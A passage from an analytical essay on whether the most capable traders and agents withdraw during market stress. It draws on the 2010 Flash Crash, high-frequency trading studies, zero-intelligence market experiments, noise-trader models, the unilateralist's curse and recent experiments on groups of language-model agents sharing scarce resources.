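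That connection normally protects both markets. If futures become slightly cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell SPY until the prices match. A big seller of futures can therefore, in effect, sell to SPY buyers too. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can sell only to people bidding for futures.

Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that this happened on 6 May. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. They also found that the fund company sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had broken down, which made the sale very expensive for the company.

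Their explanation fits the claim about capable agents rather well. Arbitrage takes fast systems, reliable data and a good understanding of how prices should be related, and a market can become fragile when the few firms that do it step back, even if hundreds of others keep trading. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, because violent selling could have caused both the crash and the divergence in related prices, and the order of events would look the same. A breakdown of arbitrage is also hard to reconcile with the joint report, which describes arbitrageurs carrying the selling from futures into shares, unless the two accounts cover different minutes. Arbitrageurs may have carried the selling across at first and then stopped shortly before prices hit bottom.

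### A second collapse, in individual shares

The futures price was already rising when the prices of hundreds of shares and funds collapsed. The regulators' staff interviewed the firms that normally trade them and found that many had stopped. Often the firms' systems had paused trading automatically because prices had moved beyond a set threshold. The pauses were meant to give people time to work out what was going on before trading resumed.

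Those people then had to decide whether to go back in. They told the regulators' staff that they weighed several dangers:

- The prices might be wrong. A share that seems to have lost half its value in a minute may be a data error, and a program that trades on an error can lose a lot of money quickly. Some public price data was in fact running late that afternoon, although the staff did not consider this a main cause of the crash.
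- They might breach their limits on losses or on the size of their positions.
- Their systems might not cope with the number of orders.
- Exchanges might cancel some of their trades afterwards.
- Something terrible might have happened that they had not yet heard about, since so many kinds of investment were falling at once.

The fear of cancelled trades removed much of the reward for staying in the market. Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash. A firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the panic and sells them a minute later at $38, for an apparent profit of $23,000. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand. The firm must then buy 1,000 shares to deliver, and at $40 each it loses $2,000. The exchange was more likely to cancel a purchase the better the bargain, and nobody knew in advance which trades it would cancel. A firm that understood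 the rules well therefore had more reason to stay out than one that only saw a cheap share.

Firms withdrew in different ways. Some widened their spreads, some offered smaller amounts, and a significant number left altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume in the falling shares had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only a few of those shares.

As a group, HFTs traded more as volume rose, and like most participants they were net sellers during the broad decline. But of the twelve HFT firms the staff examined closely, six cut back at some point after 2:45. Two of those largely stopped for the rest of the day, and the other four returned after breaks of between one and 21 minutes. The staff therefore found that some fast firms withdrew from trading shares, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues found little withdrawal in futures. Differences between the two markets may partly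 explain this. The E-mini trades in one place at one price, while a US share trades on many venues, so a firm in doubt about its data has far more to check.

When a small investor sells shares through a broker, a wholesale firm called an internalizer usually buys them itself, so the order seldom reaches an exchange. On 6 May many internalizers stopped doing this and sent most or all of the orders to the exchanges, where they competed with other sell orders for the few remaining buyers.

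Adverse selection doesn't explain this well. Small investors rarely know more than the internalizers, which is why their orders are normally attractive to fill. More likely, the internalizers didn't want to risk owning shares whose value they could no longer judge.

### How a share sold for a cent

Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which work like the stop orders in the futures market. Someone who owned shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 each, might have left an instruction to sell if the price fell to $35. When it did, the instruction became a market order, which means an order to sell immediately at the best price available. On a normal day, that price would have been a few cents below $35.

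But the ordinary bids had gone, leaving only stub quotes, which are placeholder offers far from the going price. Exchange rules required some market makers to offer to buy and sell at all times but did not say how close to the market their prices had to be. A firm that didn't want to trade could meet its duty by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000, never expecting anyone to accept. The exchange's computers matched orders to the best available offer, however far it was from the going price, so some Accenture shares sold for a cent. Orders to buy at any price also met stub quotes, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's, worth about $34, traded at $99,999.99.

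No one in these trades had decided that Accenture was worth a cent. The seller had left an instruction to sell, perhaps weeks earlier, and the buyer, a professional market maker, had posted a one-cent bid to meet its obligation to quote. The crudest pricing rule in the market did set the price, but it belonged to the kind of agent whose withdrawal had caused the problem. Its placeholder bid was still binding even though the firm was no longer using its judgement to price the stock.

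Funds accounted for a disproportionate share of these trades. In a 2012 article for the CFA Institute, Madhavan found that the fragmentation of a security's trading across venues helped explain how extreme its price moves were. Trading tended to be especially fragmented in funds that reached stub-quote prices. This is consistent with Menkveld and Yueshen's argument, since buyers on one venue are little help to a seller on another when nobody connects the two.

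That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the security's 2:40 price. The rule covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but a sale at 59 percent below the 2:40 price was not cancelled. Over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Regulators later banned stub quotes.

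### What the day says about each link

There is good evidence that staying in the market became more costly during the crash. Firms named specific risks that had grown, and some, such as cancelled trades and unreliable data, hardly exist in calm markets. The rewards for staying had also grown, as the $2,000 gain on a single futures contract shows. But nobody knew at 2:45 that the price would recover, so traders couldn't count on that gain.

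The link between capability and withdrawal is the most disputed part of the argument. Capable firms plainly did withdraw from individual shares, but it is much less clear that they did so because they were capable, or sooner than others. In futures, the fastest intermediaries changed their behaviour less than the slower ones. In shares, many firms left because a preset threshold was reached, which is a crude rule even when a sophisticated firm has written it. Judgement mattered more in deciding when to return. The joint report has no comparison group of less capable market makers in the same shares, so it cannot show whether they would have stayed longer.

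Crude agents were largely left to set prices in the worst-hit shares, where stop-loss orders and stub quotes were nearly all that remained. The futures market was never left to simple rules, because high-frequency traders still accounted for about half of trading in the seconds before the pause, although stop orders did push the price down the last few points.

There is little evidence in the records that misaligned agents took over. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders, including on 6 May, by placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. It is doubtful that his orders caused the crash, and the seller that contributed most to it was only trying to reduce its risk.

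A price of one cent is worse than the $35 or so that an ordinary market maker would have paid. Retail orders are small, so even a few firms bidding sensible prices in each share would probably have prevented most of the absurd trades. In the futures market, keeping intermediaries trading would not have been enough without more capital behind them, a slower seller or a pause that gave other buyers time to arrive. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. If every intermediary had stayed and bought up to its usual limit, they would have absorbed less than a fifth of that difference.

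## In other market shocks, did the most capable traders leave first?

The Flash Crash happened on a single afternoon, when firms may have behaved unusually. Smaller shocks are far more common, and some exchanges record what type of trader placed each order, so researchers can compare how the same types of firm acted in hundreds or even thousands of sudden price moves.

### Falling prices in Paris

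Designated market makers are firms that agree with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell, in return for lower fees. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied whether these firms kept buying when prices fell sharply, using data on 37 large French shares that traded in Paris in 2013.

They looked for falls in which the price kept moving the same way instead of jumping up and down. A simplified version of their test is

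*T* = (sum of recent price changes) ÷ √(sum of their squares).

Say a price changes 25 times, by one cent each time. If 13 of the changes are falls and 12 are rises, *T* is −1 ÷ 5, or −0.2. If all 25 are falls, *T* is −25 ÷ 5, or −5. The full test gives more weight to recent changes and measures volatility over a longer period. Bellia and colleagues called a fall extreme if its result dropped below a threshold that averaged −4.9, which ordinary price changes should almost never reach.

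They found 148 extreme falls, which on average lasted 9.5 minutes and took 1.35 percent off the price. In 121 of them, which I'll call isolated falls, at most four shares fell at once, and usually only one did. The other 27, which I'll call broad falls, came on two days: 14 shares fell together on one day and 13 on the other.

The French market regulator labels traders as high-frequency based on how quickly they cancel orders. It separates specialist firms, such as Citadel and Virtu, from investment banks that also trade at high speed, such as Goldman Sachs. Each order carries a flag showing whether the trader was making markets, trading for itself or acting for a client. All the designated market makers in the sample were high-frequency traders, so the study has no slower market makers to compare them with.

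In isolated falls, the banks' market makers bought throughout. Their net purchases in each ten-second interval were 0.18 to 0.29 standard deviations above normal. The specialist firms' market makers bought much less, and the evidence that they bought at all is weak.

In broad falls, the banks' market makers switched to selling. During the last third of the fall, their net purchases were 0.37 standard deviations below normal. Slower traders bought at every stage, and their net purchases reached 0.54 standard deviations above normal near the end.

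The specialist firms' trading is harder to interpret. They sold during the middle of broad falls, but mostly through standing offers that other traders accepted. Near the end, they bought by accepting other traders' offers while still selling through their own, and their purchases and sales roughly cancelled out. So the evidence that market makers used up liquidity in broad falls comes mainly from the banks.

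### Who gained and who lost

| Trader group | Average profit per isolated fall | Average profit per broad fall |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers at banks | −€2,800 | −€76 |
| Market makers at specialist firms | −€164 | −€378 |
| Banks trading for themselves | €2,239 | €5,396 |
| Slower traders acting for clients | −€438 | −€3,165 |
| Slower traders trading for themselves | €1,375 | −€765 |

Many of these averages are too noisy to distinguish from zero, including the slower traders' losses in broad falls. But the banks' market makers clearly lost money in isolated falls and avoided such losses in broad ones. A separate estimate by Bellia and colleagues, which tracks profits every ten seconds, suggests that both groups of market makers made money in broad falls, mainly at the expense of slower traders.

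Banks trading for themselves were probably the best-informed group. They sold early, and prices stayed lower afterwards. In broad falls, the rebound was about half as large as the lasting drop. These banks helped start the falls and profited from them instead of withdrawing, which fits Glosten and Milgrom's point that knowing an asset's value is a reason to trade.

The market makers had less information but seem to have noticed informed trading. In broad falls, the banks' market makers sold more near the end if banks trading for themselves had sold more earlier. In isolated falls, they did the reverse. They were therefore capable in that respect, and they responded to informed trading by withdrawing their support, as the claim about capable agents predicts.

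But the 27 broad falls came from only two events, on the mornings of 17 April and 3 September. On 17 April, the French government had announced new austerity measures after cutting its growth forecast. Bellia and colleagues know of no major news behind the falls on 3 September. Shares that fall together on the same morning don't provide independent evidence, and statistical corrections can do little to make up for having only two events.

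### Breadth or severity

A much larger American study, *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), found a similar pattern. High-frequency traders on average supplied liquidity when one share moved sharply but took it when several did. Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017) includes the study's accepted manuscript.

The researchers used data on 40 large Nasdaq shares in 2008 and 2009, in which 26 firms are classed as HFTs. They divided each share's trading into ten-second intervals, 45.2 million in all. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they labelled the 0.1 percent of intervals with the largest price changes as extreme price moves. That gave 45,200 moves, both up and down, with an average size of about half a percent.

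When only one stock made an extreme move, HFTs traded a net 1,296 shares against the move, or about 6 percent of the shares traded. When two stocks moved at once, HFTs' net trading was close to zero. When three did, HFTs traded a net 389 shares per stock in the direction of the move. Across all moves involving more than one stock, they traded an average of 549 shares in that direction, or about 5 percent of the shares traded.

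The two studies looked at largely different events, because the American method picks out single ten-second jumps and the French one picks out steady slides. When Bellia and colleagues applied the American method to their own data, it caught only 39 of their 148 falls. Both studies still found the same split between narrow and broad shocks, using different methods in different countries and years, so it is less likely that two unusual days in Paris explain the result.

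HFTs don't seem to leave because a price move is severe. In the American data, they supplied a net 116 shares during the smallest quarter of extreme moves and 546 during the largest. A steep fall in a single stock may even attract them, because the price is more likely to have overshot. Another essay in Sokolov's thesis found that liquidity providers in general tended to stay during large price movements within the day, apparently because they expected a reversal. Its definition of "large" was much looser, though, covering the biggest tenth of price movements.

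One reason breadth would matter so much is that a trader's risks add up. A firm willing to hold $1 million of falling stocks can put it all into one stock, but if ten fall together it has only $100,000 for each. Holding ten different stocks normally spreads the risk, but this helps much less when they are all falling for the same reason.

To measure this risk, Brogaard and colleagues estimated how much HFTs could lose in the next ten seconds on what they had just bought or sold, if prices moved against them by an amount seen about once in a hundred intervals. This potential loss was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one share made an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten did. Even $5,000 is a tiny sum for 26 trading firms. The data exclude what the firms already held and what they traded elsewhere, so they show that risk rose but not that any firm reached its limit.

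The information explanation also has a weakness. The banks' market makers kept buying during isolated falls in Paris, even though those falls also reflected informed selling and the market makers lost money in them. A broad fall may be a clearer sign of bad news, or the firms may have been able to bear losses in one share but not in fourteen. The records can't distinguish between these explanations, because the firms would sell in the same falls under either one.

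The American results are also limited evidence of withdrawal. HFTs normally trade in the direction of price changes, and after adjusting for the size of the move, they did so less than usual even when several shares moved together. The data combine all 26 firms, so they cannot show whether the most capable ones left.

The time scale also matters. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that HFTs worsened crashes lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. These results may be compatible with those of Brogaard and colleagues, although the paper presents them as contradictory. A firm that sells for one second and buys for the next nine could count as a buyer in a ten-second total.

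Very short crashes can also happen without any traders leaving. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 sudden jumps and drops in US share prices. They traced about 68 percent to orders that swept through one exchange's order book, even though other exchanges might have had better prices deeper in their own books. The data do not identify trader types, but they show why a sudden drop is poor evidence that capable traders withdrew.

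### What the Paris contracts allowed

A designated market maker in Paris had to quote both buy and sell prices for 95 percent of the trading session. The session lasts eight and a half hours, so a firm could be absent for about 25 minutes, more than twice the length of an average extreme fall. Even while present, it could meet the rule with quotes far from the market price.

Other rules required offering the best price for part of the time and filling a minimum proportion of trades. From June 2013, the minimum time at the best price was 10 percent for each share and 25 percent across the whole group of shares. These were monthly averages, so presence on quiet days could make up for absence in a crisis. The contract had no special reward for staying during stress.

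The ordinary reward for supplying liquidity was far too small to offset the losses. The exchange paid firms about €20 per million euros of trades in which they supplied liquidity. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the banks' market makers earned about €25 from this per extreme fall. Even if they had bought everything that others sold, they would have earned only about €160, compared with an average loss of €2,800 in isolated falls.

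The banks' market makers may have stayed in isolated falls because they could afford the losses. Losing €2,800 in each of 121 falls comes to about €340,000, while they made about €5.5 million before fees over the year. It may also be hard to tell in time which dips will become extreme falls, and a firm that stopped trading at every dip would miss many profitable trades.

Losing the same amount in each of the 27 broad falls would have cost the firms only about €76,000 more. The true cost would probably have been higher, because broad falls were deeper. Still, judging by their yearly profits, the firms seem to have stepped back because staying was a bad deal, not because they couldn't afford it.

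### When volunteers leave and the obliged stay

Stricter duties seem to have worked better in Toronto, at least in ordinary conditions. *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2013) studied 1,286 stocks over 245 trading days in 2006. Each stock had one designated market maker, which had to keep its spread below a set maximum and guarantee to fill orders up to a certain size. In return, it paid lower fees and could step ahead of other traders in the queue for incoming orders.

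Other firms made markets only when they wanted to. The exchange didn't label these volunteers, so Anand and Venkataraman built a statistical model of how designated market makers traded and looked for other accounts that matched it. Accounts matched more closely if they often waited for others to accept their offers, switched frequently between owning and owing shares, and held little overnight. The volunteers matched the model even better than the designated firms did, so they were probably not a weaker group.

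Volunteers took part more often when prices were volatile. They traded a given share on 31 percent of its calmest days and 42 percent of its most volatile ones. They also took part slightly more often on the day before a company announced its earnings, when the risk of trading with someone better informed should be high. This suggests that stress doesn't always make taking part less worthwhile, since large price swings also create more chances to earn the spread.

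The most capable traders left when trading was thin. Their participation fell from 44 percent on the busiest days to 28 percent on the quietest, and from 22 percent to 4 percent in the smallest companies' shares. When few people are trading, a market maker that buys shares may have to hold them for a long time before selling them. Designated market makers still traded the smallest companies' shares on more than 70 percent of the quietest days.

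On days when no volunteers took part in trading a share, the designated firm's largest holding during the day was five to ten times as big as on other days, and its profits were lower. Buyers and sellers were still left with a professional firm working under a contract, rather than just a stub quote.

A later version of the same work, *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2015), also finds that market makers tend to scale back together, both within a share and across many shares. This supports the rival possibility that similar agents all leave at once. The designated firm softened the effect in both large and small shares. But 2006 had nothing like the Flash Crash, so the Toronto results can't show whether designated firms would have stayed through a severe crisis.

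### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014, a sudden shock in the market for US government bonds affected fast and slow market makers differently. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. in New York, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Bond yields fall when prices rise, so prices surged briefly. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with staff of four other public bodies, found no single cause.

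The staff had records that separated bank-dealers from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, often at very high speed. Bank-dealers widened their spreads and for a time made few or no offers in the main electronic order books for bonds. The trading firms kept their spreads tight but offered smaller amounts. They also took a larger share of all trading during those twelve minutes, both by accepting other traders' offers and by continuing to make their own.

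The banks withdrew more as measured by price, while the trading firms accounted for most of the reduction in the quantity of standing offers. But the trading firms normally supplied the vast majority of those offers. If one group supplies 80 of every 100 bonds on offer and everyone cuts back by half, that group accounts for 40 of the 50 bonds that disappear, even though it cut back by the same proportion as everyone else.

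Even the banks did not withdraw everywhere. The New York Fed's *October 15 Dealer to Customer Analysis* found that the prices dealers quoted to customers generally remained tight, apart from a temporary widening. This is plausibly because a dealer knows which customer is asking, whereas in an anonymous order book it cannot tell whether the next order comes from a pension fund or from a faster trader who has noticed something the dealer has not.

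The fastest firms did not simply leave the market to slower ones. Trading never stopped, and the prices of bonds and bond futures stayed closely linked. But the quantities firms offered to trade had already dropped sharply in the hour before the surge, partly because trading was heavy and partly because both groups had changed how they quoted.

Two more recent crashes are harder to use as evidence. On 24 August 2015, unreliable price data kept arbitrageurs out of some US exchange-traded funds, but that doesn't show whether the best of them left first. In the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed many positions that traders had financed with borrowed money. We can't tell from an empty order book who chose to leave unless records separate those closures from voluntary exits.

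### Slower is not the same as cruder

Slower traders did the most to support prices in the broad falls in Paris, but it is unclear how skilled they were, because the regulator classifies traders as fast or slow based on how quickly they cancel orders. A fund that spent months valuing a company would count as slow, and so would someone who placed an order last week and forgot about it.

Some of the slower traders' behaviour looks deliberate. After isolated falls reached their lowest point, they began to buy more than usual, as if they had noticed a bargain. Those trading for themselves made an average profit of €1,375 per isolated fall. In broad falls, they bought all the way down and may have lost money, which would also happen if forgotten orders were being filled one after another.

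However, their losses are weak evidence of poor judgement. Bellia and colleagues measured profits only until about half an hour after the low point of an average fall. An investor who plans to own a share for ten years may be happy to buy it 2 percent cheaper, even if the price falls further in the next five minutes.

Bellia and colleagues also took the 0.1 percent of moments with the heaviest selling and compared those that became extreme falls with those that did not. Slower traders put in much more money when no extreme fall followed. Market makers, the fast firms with a duty to quote, were often selling in both cases. In these data, whether the price held up seems to have depended more on buying by slower traders than on market makers.

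That is nearly the opposite of the worry that prices go wrong once the fast, sophisticated traders leave. But the comparison cannot establish cause and effect. Slow traders may have prevented some falls by buying, or they may have bought because there was no bad news.

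## Are outcomes worse when simple agents set them?

If capable agents leave and simple ones decide what happens, the result might still be acceptable. Economists have tested this by building markets from traders with no skill.

### Random bids in an orderly market

In 1993, Gode and Sunder compared human traders with computer programs that chose prices at random. Ladley (2012) reviews that experiment and later work in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market in the 1993 experiment had 12 traders, some buyers and some sellers. Each buyer had a private value for the good, and each seller had a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 150 paid 90 to a seller with a cost of 50, the buyer gained 60 and the seller gained 40. Traders could call out a bid or an offer at any time, and a trade took place when a bid and an offer met.

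The human traders were business students. The programs generated random whole-number prices from 1 to 200 without using any information about the market. One version of the programs was blocked from naming prices at which it would lose money, and the other was not.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible, in five markets with different values and costs. Efficiency was close to 99 percent for both the students and the random traders that could not trade at a loss. It was about 90 percent or lower for the random traders without that limit.

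A small example shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose three buyers value the good at 150, 120 and 70, and three sellers have costs of 50, 80 and 130. The largest possible total gain is 140, reached when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. Without the limit, the seller with a cost of 130 might sell to the buyer with a value of 70, for a combined loss of 60. With the limit, no price would allow that trade. The buyer with a value of 70 also can't bid more than 70, so the other two buyers usually outbid it. That buyer might still trade with the seller whose cost is 50, and the total gain would then be at most 90.

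The limit prevents losing trades that a trader's judgement would otherwise prevent. The stop-loss orders filled at stub quotes in the Flash Crash had no such limit, so they worked like the random traders that could trade at a loss.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results and traces them to a subtle, previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that refusing to trade at a loss was no longer enough to make the market efficient when traders couldn't keep drawing new random prices after a bad draw. Learning greatly improved efficiency in that version but slightly reduced it when traders could draw again. Skill therefore seems to matter more when agents have fewer chances to make up for a mistake.

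Random traders were also significantly less efficient than people in comparable experiments when several markets were connected, according to *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*. This is a serious limitation for share trading because shares trade on many venues.

Efficiency in these experiments measures whether the goods end up with the traders who value them most, not whether prices are stable or accurate. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some important market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. The original experiment also gave each trader a private value that nobody else could know better, which rules out adverse selection. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple agents can run a calm, well-designed market, but weak evidence about a market under stress.

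### A market with only slow traders

In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues simulated a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. The slow traders acted on fixed schedules. They either bought when the price was below the share's true value and sold when it was above, or followed the recent trend, and they tended to switch to whichever rule had made more money.

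The fast traders acted only after a large enough price change. Each then chose to buy or sell with equal probability and based the size of its order on the offers available on the other side.

Jacob Leal and colleagues defined a flash crash as a price drop of at least 5 percent that recovered within 30 minutes. Their simulations with both fast and slow traders averaged 8.8 flash crashes per run of 1,200 trading sessions. With only slow traders, there were no flash crashes, and price volatility was three-quarters lower.

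This shows that a market can be stable without its fastest traders, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the most capable ones leave. The fast traders in the model decided by coin flip, while many of the slow ones traded on the share's true value. Removing the fast traders removed speed and sudden reactions to price changes, and arguably raised the average skill.

The model suggests that having only some fast traders active can be worse than having none. The chance that at least three-quarters of the active fast traders will sell is 31 percent when four are active, but only 2 percent when 20 are. Crashes happened when fast traders placed mostly sell orders and the gap between bids and offers was wide. The fall in price then brought in many more fast traders, whose orders were more evenly split between buying and selling, which helped the price recover.

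Quick cancellation made flash crashes more frequent but shorter. When fast traders left unfilled orders in place for 20 sessions instead of one, the number of crashes fell from 8.8 to 1.0 per run. But the average crash lasted 24 minutes instead of 14, because old orders near the crash price slowed the recovery.

In the Paris data, too, prices seem to have depended more on slow traders' buying than on market makers.

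### Traders who profit from their own mistakes

Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that speculators who push prices away from true values must buy high and sell low. If so, their losses should eventually drive them out, so crude agents would not set prices for long. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann challenged this argument in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990).

Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs as if those beliefs were information. In the 1990 model, their beliefs change unpredictably. Sophisticated traders know what the asset is worth, but they will have to sell it soon, and by then the noise traders may have become gloomier. This risk discourages sophisticated traders from betting heavily against the noise traders, even if the asset itself is perfectly safe.

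Suppose half the traders are noise traders and there is one share per trader. In each period, the noise traders are equally likely to judge next period's price correctly or to overestimate it by $4. These changing beliefs make the shares risky, so all traders want an expected gain of $4 per share to hold one share, $2 per share to hold half a share, and so on.

When the noise traders are right, everyone holds one share and gains $4 on average. When they are too optimistic, they push the price up until the true expected gain is only $2 per share. Sophisticated traders then hold half a share each and gain $1. The noise traders think the gain will be $6 per share, so they hold one and a half shares each and gain $3. Over both situations, noise traders average $3.50 per period and sophisticated traders average $2.50.

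The noise traders earn more because they bear more of the risk that their own changing beliefs create. The sophisticated traders hold the least when the noise traders are most mistaken. This fits the worry about capable agents withdrawing, except that here the crude agents come first and their presence causes the withdrawal.

The result depends on the noise traders being too optimistic, but not by too much. If they were equally likely to overestimate the price by $6 or $10, they would lose an average of 25 cents per period and the sophisticated traders would gain 25 cents. Higher average earnings also don't guarantee survival, since noise traders take bigger risks and may be ruined by a run of bad luck. Traders in the model live for only two periods, so their losses can't build up. The model shows that losses won't necessarily remove crude traders, but it doesn't show that those traders will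 last.

### When one agent can act alone

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once he did. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of a general problem. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly think a harmful act is a good idea, even if they all mean well.

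Suppose an act would do harm, with a true value of −1. Five agents each estimate its value and act if their estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical error (the standard deviation) of 0.5. Each agent then has a 2.3 percent chance of acting, and the chance that at least one of the five acts is 11 percent.

If a crude agent whose typical error is 2 replaces one of them, it has a 31 percent chance of acting, and the chance that at least one agent acts rises to 37 percent. When at least one agent acts, the crude agent is among those acting about 84 percent of the time and acts alone about 76 percent of the time.

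Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should consider what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of acting, and act only if its estimate of the act's value is well above zero. In their example with equally accurate agents, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. But if our four careful agents adopt a threshold of 1 and the crude agent doesn't, the act still happens 31 percent of the time, almost always because of the crude agent. If the crude agent adopts the threshold too, this falls to 16 percent. Restraint therefore works best if the agent with the worst judgement also practises it, but that agent may be the least likely to see the need.

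Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to this argument. Much of what people now see as progress came from individuals who acted when most of their contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a little rashness helped. Both replies are plausible, but they leave it uncertain whether rash agents do more good than harm, which depends on whether everyone else is too cautious or right to hold back.

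### AI agents sharing a scarce resource

The physicist Neil Johnson tested whether more sophisticated AI agents make better use of a limited resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. If too many try, the resource overloads. An agent scores a point if it tries and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is one. Otherwise it loses a point.

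The agents used very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent figures. Some agents tended to follow their model's forecast, and others to do the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, agents adjusted this tendency by trial and error, and in the most sophisticated group they also formed factions with similar agents. The simplest agents chose at random, with odds set by the available room. If there was room for two of the seven, each tried with probability 2/7.

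The coin-flippers did best when the resource was scarce. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, whereas coin-flippers would do so in about 26 percent. The results reversed once there was room for more than about half the agents. With room for five, the two most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the resource, while coin-flippers would do so in about 36 percent of rounds.

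When the resource was scarcest, agents in the most sophisticated group who followed their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds. Since the resource was nearly always overloaded, they must have won mainly by holding back while others crowded in. This closely fits the claim that agents who see trouble coming withdraw and leave the rest to cause it. But the agents that crowded in used the same kinds of small models, so the two groups differed more in disposition than in capability.

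The coin-flippers also had an advantage in this comparison because their designer set the odds using the size of the group and the capacity of the resource, neither of which the AI agents knew. Like the random traders that could not trade at a loss, the coin-flippers did well because someone had built good judgement into their rule.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested larger models in groups of three or four and told them the capacity. With four agents and room for two, the more capable models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused an overload in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the less capable ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. The rate for agents that decide by coin flip is 31.25 percent.

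Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between large and small models. One is the personality each agent was instructed to have. With three large-model agents and room for one, overloads ranged from 25 percent of rounds when all were told to be cautious to 89 percent when all were told to be optimistic. That range is more than three times the gap between the large and small models.

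Similar reasoning can make agents crowd together. If *N* agents are equally likely to try and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be if they chose independently. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, which makes both overloads and wasted capacity more likely.

A small experiment with newer models found a similar problem. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point, and the others lost one. The agents used either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 more per round than the Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents scored 0.33 less. When all 11 used Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 per round, compared with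 0.26 when all used Flash-Lite. Agents flipping a fair coin would lose about 0.25. Each result comes from only one to three runs, so the single Pro agent's small advantage may be due to chance.

Good information can help even a group that coordinates badly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents jobs to complete on two servers. In one test with Claude Haiku 5.5, nine agents learned that a server with room for six jobs was working again. All nine chose it and left the other server idle, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. Sharing the information still reduced missed deadlines from about 30 percent to 19 percent. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread out the requests and increased the number of jobs completed.

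*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared AI traders with noise traders that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as AI traders replaced noise traders. But when every AI trader saw commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error with only AI traders in the market rose to between five and seven times the error with only noise traders. The noise traders did better in that comparison because the commentary did not affect their trades.

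Smaller models can also do well after larger ones drop out. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents spend energy on deciding and working, and earn it by completing jobs. When the number of available jobs fell from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models were active for fewer rounds on average. Three small models stayed active throughout and remained efficient, and in the cooperative version two of them earned more energy per unit spent than with 12 jobs. These figures measure each agent's efficiency, so they don't show whether the group as a whole did better.

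### When simple agents do harm

The harm a crude agent can do depends heavily on whether it can decide alone. The table uses the same four careful agents and one crude agent as before, and adds a useful act with a true value of 1. Agents favour an act if they estimate its value to be positive.

| Rule | Who takes part | Chance of the harmful act | Chance of the useful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | All five | 37% | Nearly 100% |
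| Majority vote | All five | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Everyone must agree | All five | Nearly 0% | 63% |
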